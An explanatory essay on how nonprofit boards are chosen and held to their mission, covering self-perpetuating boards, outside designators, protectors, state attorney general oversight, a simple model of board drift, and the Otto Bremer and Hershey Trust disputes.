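# Who chooses the trustees: self-perpetuating boards, outside appointment and vetoes as ways to keep a nonprofit to its mission

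## Who appoints, removes and overrules a nonprofit's board

A nonprofit is an organization that exists to pursue a stated purpose, such as running a hospital or paying for research, and has no owners to whom it could pay a profit. A board holds final legal authority over it. Lawyers call the board's members directors when the nonprofit is a corporation and trustees when it is a trust. They hire and fire the chief executive, approve the budget and, in many nonprofits, can rewrite the purpose. The founders usually choose the first board, and some rule has to determine who replaces its members when they leave or die. If the nonprofit lasts long enough, that rule may matter as much to its mission as the founders' written statement of it.

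### No owners

A company's shareholders lose money when its directors run it badly, so they have a reason to vote the directors out or sell to a buyer who will. A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by ten state and federal charity officials, traces much of the need for government supervision to the fact that neither the board nor anyone else has a financial stake in watching how the organization performs. Americans gave away about $557 billion in 2023, but donors are badly placed to monitor how their money is used. Unlike a customer, who knows whether the goods arrived, someone who gives to cancer research has little way of telling where the money went.

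The law relies on fiduciary duty in place of an owner's self-interest. Directors must act with care and loyalty for the organization and its purpose, not for themselves or whoever appointed them, even if that was an outside body. This duty is worth little unless someone can enforce it, and few people can. California lets a director sue over a breach of charitable trust or over self-dealing, as Chief Justice Guerrero explained in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Donors generally cannot sue. In many states the attorney general is responsible for enforcing charitable purposes in court, and often nobody else can.

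### Trust or corporation

Most American nonprofits of any size take one of two legal forms, which differ most in who can change the purpose. A charitable trust is a purpose trust, in which trustees hold property under a written instrument to pursue a purpose rather than to benefit named people. According to Mayer's *Donor Intent* (2003), a guide for people setting up foundations, trustees who want to depart from the instrument must generally ask a court, and the attorney general is ordinarily a party to the case. Unless the founder reserved a power to modify the trust, a court will alter its purpose only under the doctrine of cy pres. The trustees must show that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the court then picks a new purpose close to the original.

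A nonprofit corporation files its articles of incorporation with the state, but not its bylaws. A majority of the directors can generally amend both, though some states also require the agreement of any voting members. The directors can change the corporation's purpose in the same way. When Mayer surveyed the law in 2003, New York was the only state that made such a change at all difficult, by requiring a court's approval and notice to the attorney general. In other states, the office that received amended articles checked little more than the formalities.

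A founder can write a stricter amendment clause into the articles. Mayer worried that an overreaching board might repeal that clause and then change the purpose, and that the attorney general might not hear of it for a long time, if ever. He advised a founder who wanted to rely on the law alone to choose a trust.

The one large exception to the corporation's freedom is a gift that a donor made for a specific purpose, to which courts apply cy pres much as they would to a trust. A corporation that has taken up new work may still hold money that it must spend on the old. In other respects, the two forms have been becoming more alike. *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (Brody 2004) found courts and legislatures applying corporate standards of care to both trustees and directors.

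### The rules for choosing a board

On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting members elect their own successors. Yale began this way in 1701, under a board of Connecticut ministers. It is the usual arrangement today. *Beyond the Board*, Klimon's lawyer's guide to the alternatives, cites a 2015 survey in which 70 percent of the charities that answered had self-perpetuating boards.

A designator is an outside person or body with a legal right to fill one or more board seats, and the person it picks is its designee. When several charities set up a joint project as a separate corporation, each may designate one director (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Starting a Nonprofit*). An ex officio seat belongs to whoever holds some other office. Yale gave ex officio seats to Connecticut's governor, lieutenant governor and six senior legislators in return for public money. They held 8 of the 19 seats but seldom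 came to meetings (Hall 2003, *A History of Nonprofit Boards in the United States*).

Voting members, such as those of a trade association, elect the directors and usually have to approve basic changes like a merger. The word "member" is misleading, since a museum's "members" may have bought only free entry. Under section 5056 of the California Corporations Code, a member is someone with the right to vote on matters such as the election of directors, a merger, a dissolution or the sale of nearly all the assets. Under the same section, a right to designate a director does not by itself make anyone a member. A nonprofit may also have a sole member, typically another organization, which elects and removes the entire board. A hospital system can control a local hospital this way.

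A protector sits outside the board and can veto certain decisions or remove trustees, but does not run the organization. The name comes from trust law, and some states have statutes on the role. Corporations can create a similar role. Klimon gives the example of a Catholic order that has handed its hospital to a lay board, but whose mother superior must still agree before the board can change the governing documents or dissolve the hospital. Decisions that the documents forbid the board to take without a named outsider's consent are called reserved powers. An early example is Harvard's charter of 1650, which gave the college's management to the president and fellows and let a separate body of overseers veto their decisions.

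Not all of these outsiders have a director's duties. Klimon writes that voting members who elect directors or approve a merger ordinarily owe the nonprofit no duty in how they vote, although some legal authority supports holding a sole member to a duty of loyalty. Anyone who takes over the board's powers also takes on the duties that come with them.

### Four questions

A name like "self-perpetuating board" is only a rough guide to who is in charge. Klimon describes a founder who wants eminent people on his foundation's board and so lets them choose their own successors, but keeps for life the power to remove any or all of them. The board is self-perpetuating in its appointments, but its members would be unwise to ignore a founder who can remove them. So it helps to ask of any structure who appoints the board, who can remove its members, who must consent to its decisions, and who can amend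 the rules that settle these matters. The answer to the last question determines how durable the other three arrangements are.

In California, a designator can appoint a board member and remove that member without cause, unless the nonprofit's documents say otherwise. Under section 5220 of the California Corporations Code, a bylaw that creates or abolishes this right generally needs the approval of the voting members, and the bylaws may also require a named outsider's consent. By default, the right lapses when the designator dies or ceases to exist. The California Legislature added this last rule in *AB 1233* (2009), after Runquist (2008), in *Nonprofit and Consumer Cooperative Cleanup*, reported to the state bar that designating bodies "all too frequently" failed to reply when a nonprofit asked them to fill a seat, which could leave a board unable to do business. A designator that still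 exists but has lost interest keeps its right to fill the seat.

An invented nonprofit corporation, the Larkmoor Institute, illustrates the four questions. Its articles commit it to studying the safety of new technologies and publishing the results free of charge. It has nine directors. Ordinary business requires five votes, and amending the governing documents requires two-thirds of the directors, or six. The state where it operates leaves amendments to the board unless the documents say otherwise.

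| Part of the structure | Who appoints | Who removes | Who must consent, and to what | Who can amend the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five board-elected seats | The sitting directors | Two-thirds of the directors | Nobody | Two-thirds of the directors |
| Two university seats | A nearby university | The university | Nobody | Two-thirds of the directors |
| Two member seats | 300 researchers, as voting members | The members | The members, to any change in these two seats | Two-thirds of the directors, with the members |
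| Protector, a retired judge | The previous protector | Nobody | The protector, to any change of purpose | Two-thirds of the directors |

Larkmoor's five board-elected directors could rewrite its purpose with the help of one other director, even though outsiders choose the other four and a judge can veto changes to the purpose. If the five agree, they can already decide all ordinary business and choose their own successors. To amend the documents they need one more vote. Suppose one of the member-elected directors joins them in voting to abolish the university's seats, which needs no consent from outside the board. The board now has seven directors, and two-thirds of seven rounds up to five, so the five can pass any further amendment by themselves. They can then abolish the judge's role as protector and rewrite the purpose, because the judge's veto covers the purpose clause but not the clause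 that created the veto.

The directors would still owe their fiduciary duties, and a court might stop them if somebody sued. A simpler protection is to add a sentence to the documents requiring the judge's consent to any change in the seats or the veto. The drawback is that the board cannot fix those rules if the judge falls ill and stops answering letters.

### Drift, capture and fidelity

A founder might fear mission drift or capture. Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization's actual aims away from its stated purpose, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. Mayer's example is the YMCA in the United States, which began as a Christian evangelical body and became much more secular. Capture is control of an organization by a group that uses it for its own ends. Atkins and colleagues describe a suit in which Minnesota's attorney general alleged that a foundation's president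 received at least $21.8 million in charitable assets and steered more than $14.8 million of it to businesses that a board member owned or co-owned. The attorney general also alleged that those businesses paid the president nearly $850,000 in consulting fees.

Larkmoor would drift if paid advice to manufacturers displaced a little more of its free research each year, with each step seeming sensible to the people who took it. It would be captured if five directors owned a consultancy and sent the firm the institute's contracts. Capture can happen quickly, and the published program may look the same afterwards. A court can usually intervene in capture because it breaches the duty of loyalty, but drift may not breach any duty that a court would recognize.

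A trustee's request to change the terms of a gift does not by itself show whether the trustee is being faithful to the donor. Beryl Buck left about $10 million of oil stock in 1975 for the benefit of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Ten years later the stock was worth $400 million, and the trustee in charge of spending the income asked a court for permission to spend some of it across the wider San Francisco Bay area. The attorney general objected that the original restriction could still be carried out. The court agreed, and the trustee resigned. Brody contrasts this outcome with the view of the law professor John Simon, who would have allowed the change on a theory of "posthumous surprise", under which Buck would not have limited the gift to the county had she known she was giving away forty times as much. On Simon's view, the trustee was being faithful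 to Buck by asking to depart from her words.

Brody also describes an Illinois case of the opposite failure, in which trustees followed a trust's wording but not its purpose. The Meyer Family Foundation was a trust set up to last fifty years. When the term ended, its three trustees closed it, as the trust instrument required, and gave its $11 million to a new foundation whose board they dominated. The attorney general argued that this evaded the time limit and entrenched the trustees, perhaps forever. The appeal court ruled for the trustees, two to one.

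A rule that stops a board from ever changing course does not guarantee that the nonprofit will stay faithful to its mission. Brody argues that society depends on a charity's fiduciaries to notice when circumstances have changed and to ask for a restriction to be modified. Any rule for choosing a board therefore rests partly on a prediction about who will judge well when a restriction should change.

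Mission drift is hard to measure. A study would need a fixed starting point, such as the founding purpose clause and the first few budgets. Readers who did not know the year or the selection rule could then score each later year's spending twice, once for departure from the founder's words and once for departure from the purpose behind them. The study could also compare nonprofits of similar age and field under different selection rules, but founders who fear drift probably choose stricter rules in the first place, which would complicate the comparison. Sometimes there is no starting point. Critics accuse the Ford Foundation of betraying Henry Ford's views, but Mayer notes that Ford left no written instructions about his philanthropy, and a law firm that searched the family and company papers found nothing on the subject.

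Some kinds of capture are easier to count. New York's attorney general once searched charities' federal tax returns by computer for loans to their officers and directors, which state law forbids, and made the offending charities recover the money.

### The attorney general

The attorney general's role comes from the English Crown's duty to defend subjects who could not defend themselves. A charitable trust often has no identifiable beneficiary who could take a bad trustee to court, so the king's law officer did it. According to the American Law Institute's draft restatement of charity law, as set out in The ALI Adviser, the attorney general can investigate, issue subpoenas, sue, and join any court case that affects charitable assets. The office may not substitute its own judgment for the board's on matters within the board's discretion, including the choice of new directors, so it has to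 persuade a court to order a change.

The state also has to find out that something is wrong, and it has very few staff to do so. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the responsible offices in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 staff for 48 states and other jurisdictions. In 31 percent of those jurisdictions, the work occupied less than one full-time person. The survey is old, but in 2025 Atkins and colleagues still described state resources as largely static, after the federal tax authority had approved more than 300,000 new charities in four years. Where the law does not require trusts to register, an attorney general may not even know that a trust exists. Lott and colleagues found that mergers were the event charities were most often required to report (43 percent), followed by voluntary dissolutions and sales of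 assets. A change in how the board chooses its members was not among the leading triggers.

Enforcement offices most often named fundraising abuses as a common area of their work, at 62 percent, compared with 36 percent for governance. Mayer thought that attorneys general tended to sue only when they saw a significant part of the community directly affected, as in the sale of a hospital. To show the range of their work on charitable assets, Atkins and colleagues pair the Minnesota suit with the theft of some $9,000 from a school volleyball club in Ohio, but both cases concern misdirected money. Attorneys general handle much of their other work by letter and private settlement, so the shortage of reported cases about mission drift is weak evidence that boards seldom drift. It does suggest that a founder worried about drift should not count on the attorney general to catch it.

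England and Wales kept the attorney general's role but gave most of the daily work to a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission. The Commission can remove and appoint trustees in serious cases, and a charitable company needs the Commission's written consent to change its purposes. Most American states don't have this consent requirement.

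## Boards that choose their own successors

An attorney general cannot simply overrule a self-perpetuating board's choice of new members, so a series of poor choices may go uncorrected for decades. Each choice may have looked sensible at the time.

### How a seat changes hands

A seat opens when a director's term ends, or when the director resigns or dies, and the timing of the vote on a successor can affect whose votes are needed. At the fictional Larkmoor Institute, the five board-elected directors have just enough votes to decide ordinary business. If one of them votes on a successor before retiring, the five can fill the seat by themselves. If one dies in office, the remaining four need the vote of a director chosen by the university or the researchers.

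On a larger board, a nominating committee of a few directors usually draws up the list of candidates, often with the chief executive's help. Directors most easily think of people they already know from business or other boards. Mayer observes that people join foundation boards for many reasons unrelated to the donor's intent, such as friendship. Some boards recruit people for an unusual contribution they can make. *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* (Dent, 2014) quotes a legal treatise on the common understanding that such recruits need not attend meetings.

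The full board normally votes on only one name for each seat, and a director with doubts about a candidate has to weigh them against the awkwardness of voting down a colleague's friend. When a director's term runs out, the same colleagues decide whether to renew it. "Once people are on there, it's very hard to dislodge them," says Keith Whitaker in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Governance*, a guide for donors who want later boards to respect their wishes.

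A founder can try to shape these choices in advance. Bill Daniels, who founded the Daniels Fund in Denver, left his directors a list of friends to call on when they needed replacements. The fund's president, Linda Childears, thought a list of qualities to look for would have been more helpful. A list of qualities can still be useful in fifty years, when the founder's friends will be too old to serve.

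### Why founders choose the rule

A self-perpetuating board is hard for outsiders to take over. They can't gain seats by signing up new members before an election or by winning a public office that comes with a seat. No outside body can dismiss the directors after a bad year, so they can support work that may take decades to produce results.

The sitting directors also know the mission from carrying it out. They have turned down projects that sounded good but did not fit, and they know which skills the board lacks. The Philanthropy Roundtable argues that trustees who worked beside a donor adapt to new circumstances more faithfully than strangers would. Daniels had not included veterans' causes in his fund's mission, but his directors knew that he admired veterans. They decided to help veterans who were homeless, disadvantaged or abusing drugs or alcohol, because he had already chosen to help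 people with those problems. Childears recalls the directors telling one another that Bill would love it. They may well have been right, but a board that had drifted far from its mission could say the same about its own favorite projects. Once everyone who knew the founder has left, no one on the board can check such a claim from memory.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, offered an economic account of how nonprofit boards could work without owners. The absence of owners reassures donors that nobody will pocket their gifts. It also means that nobody can buy a badly run nonprofit and dismiss its board, so managers and directors could collude with little fear of losing their positions. Fama and Jensen thought the usual makeup of nonprofit boards was a response to this danger. Few employees have a vote, and the outside directors are generally substantial donors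 who serve without pay. By continuing to give money or time, these directors show other donors that they take oversight seriously.

This explanation fits an opera house that raises money every year. It is less convincing for an endowed foundation whose only donor died long ago, because the directors may be drawing fees from the endowment instead of adding to it. When a board chooses its own successors, donors also have no say in who fills the next seat unless they already sit on the board.

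### Why critics distrust it

Mayer calls it unwise to rely on a self-perpetuating board to follow a donor's intent, especially forever. Nothing but the directors' own restraint ensures that they choose new members for their loyalty to that intent.

Dent, a law professor, used nonprofits to test the theory that company directors would govern more wisely if shareholders could not press them for quick results. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so on this theory their directors should be models of far-sighted management. Dent found that writers on nonprofits almost unanimously describe the boards as poorly informed, unsure what their job is, prone to quarrels and dominated by the chief executive. In practice, he writes, the chief executive picks the board as much as the board picks the chief executive. Where that is true, an employee has in effect taken over the board's right to choose its own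 members.

Dent concluded that nonprofit boards are weak mainly because they choose their own successors, whereas shareholders elect company directors. He considered several other explanations but gave them less weight. Most nonprofit directors serve without pay, but he doubted that a fee would do much to motivate people who are already well off. Courts hold nonprofit and company directors to similar duties and seldom make either pay damages for carelessness. Company directors often own shares, but usually too few to give them much of an incentive.

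Dent's evidence does not quite establish this. It consists largely of judgments in handbooks and management books, and widespread complaints that boards are weak do not show how they would have done under another selection rule. Dent also concedes that contested elections for company boards are extremely rare, so the board's own nominees usually run unopposed. Many company boards therefore pick their successors much as nonprofit boards do, although a buyer can still take over a company whose share price has fallen. Nonprofits have no share price from which outsiders could spot trouble. Surveys that compare elected with self-perpetuating nonprofit boards come closer to testing the effect of the selection rule.

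Companies do provide better evidence on one of Dent's worries, that directors go easy on the person who brought them in. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors at large American companies who had joined after the current chief executive took office. Where this share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. They were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to performance, and their companies invested more. Counting only the independent directors who had joined before the chief executive gave a better indication of close supervision than the usual count of all independent directors.

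The study applies only partly to nonprofits. It concerns loyalty to a chief executive, while directors on a self-perpetuating board may owe their seats to one another. A board could also supervise its chief executive closely and still change the mission. But a nonprofit's chief executive benefits from turnover in the same way. If every director serves nine years, a chief executive who stays for nine years will see every seat change hands, even if nobody meant to pack the board.

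### A model of drift in small steps

Conscientious directors can still change a board a great deal if each successor they choose leans slightly in the same direction. A simple model illustrates how much, though it isn't evidence about real boards.

Let each director's view of the mission be a point on a line, with the founder's aim at zero. At Larkmoor, zero might stand for free public research, and higher numbers for more paid advice to manufacturers. The board has *n* seats. At each appointment the longest-serving member leaves, and the newcomer's position is the average of the whole board, including the departing member, plus a bias *b* and a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The bias could be unintentional, for instance if the directors meet more people from industry than from universities.

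Ignoring the random part isolates the effect of the bias. If the board drifts steadily, each newcomer is a distance *d* beyond the one before, so the members are evenly spaced, with the longest-serving furthest back. The board's average is then (*n* − 1)*d*/2 behind its newest member. The next newcomer will be *d* ahead of the newest member, and so (*n* + 1)*d*/2 ahead of the average. By assumption this gap equals *b*, so the long-run shift per appointment is *d* = 2*b*/(*n* + 1).

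The random part has a lasting effect too, because the board goes on to choose directors who resemble its members, including the unusual one. Random choices in opposite directions partly cancel, so the spread they cause after *T* appointments is about 2*s*√*T*/(*n* + 1). For a board with nine seats and a bias one-tenth the size of *s*, the results over thirty years are as follows.

| Time each director serves | Appointments in 30 years | Shift from bias | Random spread |
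|---|---|---|---|
| Nine years | 30 | 0.6*s* | 1.1*s* |
| Three years | 90 | 1.8*s* | 1.9*s* |

A bias this small would be almost impossible to see in any one appointment, because candidates routinely differ by ten times as much. Shorter service triples its effect over the thirty years because the board makes three times as many choices. On the board with nine-year service, chance matters more than bias, so an observer who found such a board far from its founder's aim after thirty years could not conclude that its members' choices had been biased. The effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of appointments, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number, so in this example the two become equal after 100 appointments.

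Adding seats does little to slow the shift from bias, because a larger board also makes more appointments, but it does reduce the random spread. A three-seat board whose members serve nine years would make ten appointments in thirty years. Its shift from bias would be 0.5*s*, close to that of the nine-seat board, and its random spread would be 1.6*s*.

Nothing in the model so far pulls the board back toward zero, the founder's aim, but designees might. Suppose they hold a share *p* of the seats and always stay at zero, while each of the other seats goes to someone at the whole board's average plus *b*. If the other members settle at a position *y*, the board's average is (1 − *p*)*y*, so *y* = (1 − *p*)*y* + *b*. This gives *y* = *b*/*p* and a board average of *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The board therefore settles 2*b* from the founder's aim if designees hold a third of the seats, and 8*b* away if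 they hold one seat in nine.

A board takes a long time to drift as far as 8*b*, so a single designee makes only a modest difference within one generation. With nine-year service and the same small bias, a nine-seat board would drift about 0.6*s* in thirty years with no designees, 0.4*s* with one and 0.2*s* with three.

These results assume that the designees' views stay fixed and that the other members are influenced by them. If the designator's aims change, the board's aims change too. If the other members ignore the designees and copy only one another, they drift about as fast as they would without them. The founder's aim may also stop being the right one, as John Simon thought had happened with Beryl Buck's gift to Marin County, and designees fixed at the founder's aim would then keep the board from changing course when it should.

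### The Otto Bremer Trust

Otto Bremer, a Minnesota banker, created a charitable trust in 1944 to relieve poverty and support education, health and good citizenship in four states. It eventually received his remaining stake in the bank holding company he had founded, and by 2021 the trust was worth more than $2 billion. Each of its three trustees may name his or her own successor, which is an extreme version of self-perpetuation.

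The first trustees were Bremer's business advisers and lawyers. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *State's Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition* (2020), all three trustees then in office had received their seats from their fathers: Charlotte Johnson in 1991, Daniel Reardon in 1992 and Brian Lipschultz in 2012. Johnson had selected her husband to succeed her, and Reardon had selected his brother. None of the trustees were descended from Bremer.

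The trustees came under scrutiny because they wanted to sell the bank and the rest of its board did not. In October 2019 they sold 7 percent of the trust's shares to 11 buyers, as part of a plan to gain enough votes to replace that board. The bank sued, and its leaders urged the attorney general, Keith Ellison, to investigate. In August 2020 Ellison asked a court to remove all three trustees, including Reardon, who had testified that "The Trust is the trustees." In the memorandum, Ellison accused them of overpaying themselves, making grants to charities where they or their relatives sat on the board, and turning a "homespun" foundation into something closer to a private equity firm.

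After a 20-day trial, Judge Robert Awsumb rejected most of these claims in April 2022. *In the Matter of the Otto Bremer Trust* (McGregor-Lowndes and Hannah, 2022) summarizes his reasoning. The founder had given the trustees broad discretion over grants, and they had disclosed their conflicts of interest to one another. Each trustee's base fee of $353,307 in 2020 was well within the limit Bremer had set, and the court had approved the method of calculating the fee five times since 2011. The judge also found no breach in the decision to pursue a sale of bank shares. But he ended a separate fee that two of the trustees charged for investment advice, according to *Attorney General Ellison Hails Court's Decision to Remove Otto Bremer Trustee* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2022).

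Ellison argued that a trustee who picks a relative to further a family legacy is serving an interest other than the trust's. The judge agreed that family legacies were not part of the trust's purpose, but he did not treat the choice of relatives as a breach. The trustees could change their minds at any time, nobody had shown that the relatives were unfit, and a court would have to approve them before they took office.

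The judge removed only Lipschultz. Justice Chutich describes his conduct in *In the Matter of the Otto Bremer Trust* (2024). Lipschultz's assistant, whom the trust employed, estimated that she spent one to two hours a day on his family's calendar, his private business and similar tasks. During the share sale he had sent abusive messages about the bank and about Johnson. He had also berated the head of Junior Achievement, a youth charity that received roughly a tenth of its revenue from the trust, because it planned to honor the chair of the bank's board. The charity returned a $1.2 million grant and ended its relationship with the trust.

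The remaining ground concerned Lipschultz's successor. In 2018 he had named his first cousin, but when the attorney general's staff asked, he told them he had named no one. He later admitted that there was a successor but refused to identify the person until he was on the witness stand. Chutich wrote that with just three trustees in charge of so large a charity, it was "imperative" for the attorney general to know who came next.

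A court of appeals upheld the removal in January 2023, and Minnesota's supreme court upheld it in February 2024. Lipschultz had argued that the courts should respect Bremer's intent when deciding whether to remove him. Chutich accepted that courts are slower to remove a trustee whom the founder chose, but pointed out that Lipschultz owed his seat to his father. On this reasoning, successors picked by the founder's trustees do not get the same protection.

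The case is better evidence of weak accountability than of mission drift. Annual grants rose from about $36 million in 2012 to more than $71 million in 2020, helped by a federal rule that such foundations distribute at least 5 percent of their assets, and the judge thought the disputed grants complied with the trust's intent. But Lipschultz admitted that he had misused the trust's resources "probably from the day" he arrived in 2012, and staff did not raise this with the trust's controller until about September 2019. His fellow trustees offered little visible resistance. According to the attorney general's memorandum, the three trustees had acted unanimously in everything since 2012, although Chutich's account shows that Johnson had been hesitant about the share sale. The attorney general began his investigation after a complaint from a bank that had its own lawyers, and a small charity in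 the bank's position might not have got as far.

Johnson and Reardon then chose the new trustee by a very different process. They considered a couple of dozen candidates and picked Frank Miley, the president of a local high school, according to the Star Tribune's *Judge approves new trustee for Otto Bremer Trust, ousted leader still appealing* (2023). They told the attorney general's office that they had no earlier business, financial or close personal relationship with him, and the office confirmed that he had no family ties to them. They had previously chosen a husband and a brother as successors. They probably acted differently this time largely because they knew that a judge and the attorney general would examine their choice.

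### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, and his wife Catherine endowed a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918 he gave it most of his fortune, including control of his company. The school's trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. Hershey left the trust company's stock to the school's trust, so the directors in effect control the shares used to elect them.

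In July 2002 the directors announced they were exploring a sale of the chocolate company. The trust held 77 percent of the votes, and the directors said they had a duty to diversify its investments. Alumni, townspeople and the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the plan almost immediately, according to Education Week (2002). Fisher asked a local court to stop the directors from committing to a sale until the court had considered the effect on the public.

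Judge Warren Morgan granted the request in September. His findings, attached to *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins 2002), describe how the board's membership had changed. Until the 1980s every director lived in or near the town of Hershey. By 2002 only 4 of the 17 did, and the others lived as far away as Los Angeles. Morgan thought a sale would probably cost the town jobs, and he doubted the stated reason for it. Pennsylvania had not imposed a duty to diversify on existing trusts, and the school's managers had told the same court in 1999 that the trust had more than enough income to run the school. They also had not explained why they couldn't raise any cash they needed by selling some shares while keeping control.

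Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction on September 18, without deciding whether the attorney general could ultimately block a lawful sale. The directors, who had a joint bid of about $10.2 billion from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes and another bid from Wrigley, then called off the sale. In an October opinion, as Convenience Store News reported in *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*, Morgan described the directors as "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve". He ordered them to tell the attorney general promptly if they again intended to sell the controlling stake.

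Whether the directors had abandoned the mission is less clear than Morgan's language implies. Hershey endowed the trust to support a school, and a school that depends on one company's shares could suffer badly if that company failed. A trustee thinking only of the children might reasonably want to spread the risk. Morgan read Hershey's purpose more broadly because Hershey had built the town, created other trusts for its residents and kept the business and the school together all his life. The directors' addresses show that recruitment had changed, but don't by themselves show that the newcomers cared less about the school. Still, people who live in a town are more likely to see what the sale of its main employer would do.

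The attorney general's office and the trust have since made several agreements on the board's conduct. According to Judge Pellegrini in *In Re Milton Hershey School* (2005), the 2002 agreement prohibited conflicts of interest and other conduct by the trust's managers that the parties considered harmful to the children. A modified agreement essentially rescinded it in 2003, and the school's alumni association sued to have it restored. An appeal court voted four to three to let the suit proceed, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association had no standing. The 2002 protections therefore lasted only as long as the attorney general and the trust wanted to keep them.

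The Hershey Trust trustees reached a further agreement with Pennsylvania's attorney general in 2013, after an investigation into matters including the trust company's 2006 purchase of a golf course. The settlement cleared the trustees of breaching their duties but required them to change some of their practices, according to *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* in Nonprofit Issues.

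By 2016 the board faced new allegations of extravagance, self-dealing and disregard for its own term limits. Members had received $6.9 million in three years, and travel, meals and lodging had cost some $362,000 in two and a half, according to press reports cited by the Daily Herald (2016). Two internal investigations had cleared the trustees of the accusations they examined, but the board agreed to another set of reforms:

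- Five of the ten members would leave by the end of 2017, and nobody could serve more than ten years.
- Pay for directors of the trust company would be $110,000 a year, with limited increases for the cost of living.
- The trust would no longer pay for first-class flights, spa treatments or relatives' travel.
- Before electing anyone, the board would give the attorney general's office 30 days' written notice, with the candidate's résumé and any relationship to sitting members.

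The last of these terms, published by FOX43 (2016), deals directly with the choice of successors. It gives the attorney general's office time to object or go to court, but no veto. The board also grew to 13 seats and hired an executive search firm when it had nine to fill, according to Fortune (2016). Both measures make it harder to fill a seat quietly with a friend, although the remaining members still vote on the candidates.

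Attorney General Kathleen Kane, whose office supervised the trustees, was under indictment and had lost her license to practice law when the 2016 agreement was announced. The announcement therefore came from the "office of the attorney general" rather than from Kane herself, according to Nonprofit Issues in *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. She was later convicted and resigned.

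### Boards that stay close to the founder

Court records make self-perpetuating boards look bad, partly because people rarely petition to remove trustees who are doing their job. Even in the Hershey case, local directors ran the school in the town Hershey had chosen, and kept control of the company that funded it, for about four decades after his death in 1945. The school was still housing and teaching 1,300 children when the dispute over the sale began.

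Other foundations have tried to give new directors a guide to the mission besides their colleagues' example. Jack Murdock, who left a fortune to charity in the Pacific Northwest, described his mission so broadly that almost any good cause would have fit. When his trust began work in 1975, the trustees went through his checkbook to see what he himself had supported, and used that record to decide what counted as "Murdockish". James Duke required the trustees of the Duke Endowment to read its entire founding document aloud once a year. A former president of the endowment says they do this every February and that it takes about 45 minutes.

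Both accounts come from the Philanthropy Roundtable, which encourages donors to protect their intent, and neither measures whether the foundations' grants changed over time. The practices do address a weakness in the model, which is that new directors get their views only from the existing board. A director who hears Duke's instructions every year can compare them with what the board is doing. But the directors still make the decisions, so the comparison helps only if they care whether the two match.

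## Seats appointed by outside bodies

The trustees of the Duke Endowment hear James Duke's instructions read every year, but they also choose the new trustees. A founder who thinks this relies too much on the trustees' good faith can let an outside body, called a designator, fill some of the seats. Designees don't owe their places to the other trustees, and in the turnover model a board with designees in a third of its seats never moved far from the founder's aim.

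Mayer gives another reason to bring in outsiders. An endowed foundation can switch to almost any good cause without losing income, so little except habit keeps it committed to its current one. A charity that lives on donations has to keep its donors, and a government agency has to satisfy politicians. Mayer thought a foundation tied to such bodies would be less likely to drift from its mission. The risk is that it will also come under the same pressures as they do.

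### How the right is written

California's *Corporations Code § 5220* lets designators appoint all or part of a nonprofit's board. They have no other powers unless the governing documents grant some, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog. Some organizations would rather be designators than voting members because they don't want to become liable for the nonprofit's debts.

The number of seats that outside bodies fill can be a poor guide to their influence. Mayer drafted sample bylaws for a founder who wants outsiders to hold only a minority of seats. Three organizations each choose one director on a board of seven, and those three directors elect the other four every two years. The three can also block amendments, which need the votes of two-thirds of the directors in office, or five out of seven. But if one organization leaves its seat empty, only six directors are in office and an amendment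 needs four votes. The four elected directors could then abolish the outside seats by themselves.

Mayer's version with an outside majority has a different weakness. Three organizations choose two directors each, and these six elect the other five. If two organizations act together, their four directors can elect all five, giving them nine of the eleven seats. The third organization's two directors could then do little except object.

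A right to nominate is weaker than a right to appoint, because the board still votes on the nominee and can refuse. The governing documents need to specify what happens after a refusal. If the outside body can only propose someone else, the board can keep refusing until it gets a person it likes.

An ex officio seat passes automatically to the next holder of the office, so nobody has to remember to fill it. But the holder may have little time for the nonprofit, as Yale found with its state officials. The Smithsonian Institution's regents include the vice president, the chief justice and six members of Congress. *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025) recounts that independent reviewers in 2007 doubted that such officials could do the work of responsible trustees. The reviewers recommended a smaller governing board, but the regents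 did not adopt the recommendation.

More than half the states have adopted a model nonprofit law from 1987, whose text and official comments appear in the South Carolina House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (1994). Like California's code, it lets whoever designated a director remove that director without cause, and written notice is enough. Vermont still has the same rule in the Vermont General Assembly's *Removal of designated or appointed directors*. The other directors do not have this power. The California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5222* requires them to get the designator's written consent before removing a designated director without cause. Under the model law, removing an ex officio director requires amending the governing documents, although a court can remove any director for fraud or gross abuse of authority.

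The model law handles a designator that stops responding less well than California law handles one that no longer exists. Unless the nonprofit's documents provide otherwise, only the designator may fill its vacant seat, and a director whose term has ended stays until a successor takes over. If the designator stops responding, the same person may therefore remain on the board for decades, or the seat may stay empty if that person dies. Runquist described a related problem with bylaws that require certain directors to be present before the board can do business. Such a rule prevents the board from outvoting a designee in secret, but it also lets the designee block all business by not attending.

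Larkmoor could give its university 90 days to fill a seat and let somebody else fill it after that. Runquist's committee proposed passing a lapsed appointment right to the members or, if there were none, to the directors. But the directors might not try very hard to get a reply from the university if they would gain the right themselves, so a second university would be a safer fallback.

### Whom a designee serves

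Suppose Larkmoor's researchers find a serious fault in a product whose manufacturer is about to pay for a new building at the university. A dean sits on Larkmoor's board as one of the university's designees. Because Larkmoor's purpose includes publishing its results, the dean has a duty to help get the study published, even if publication harms the university. But the university can remove the dean from the board immediately, without giving a reason.

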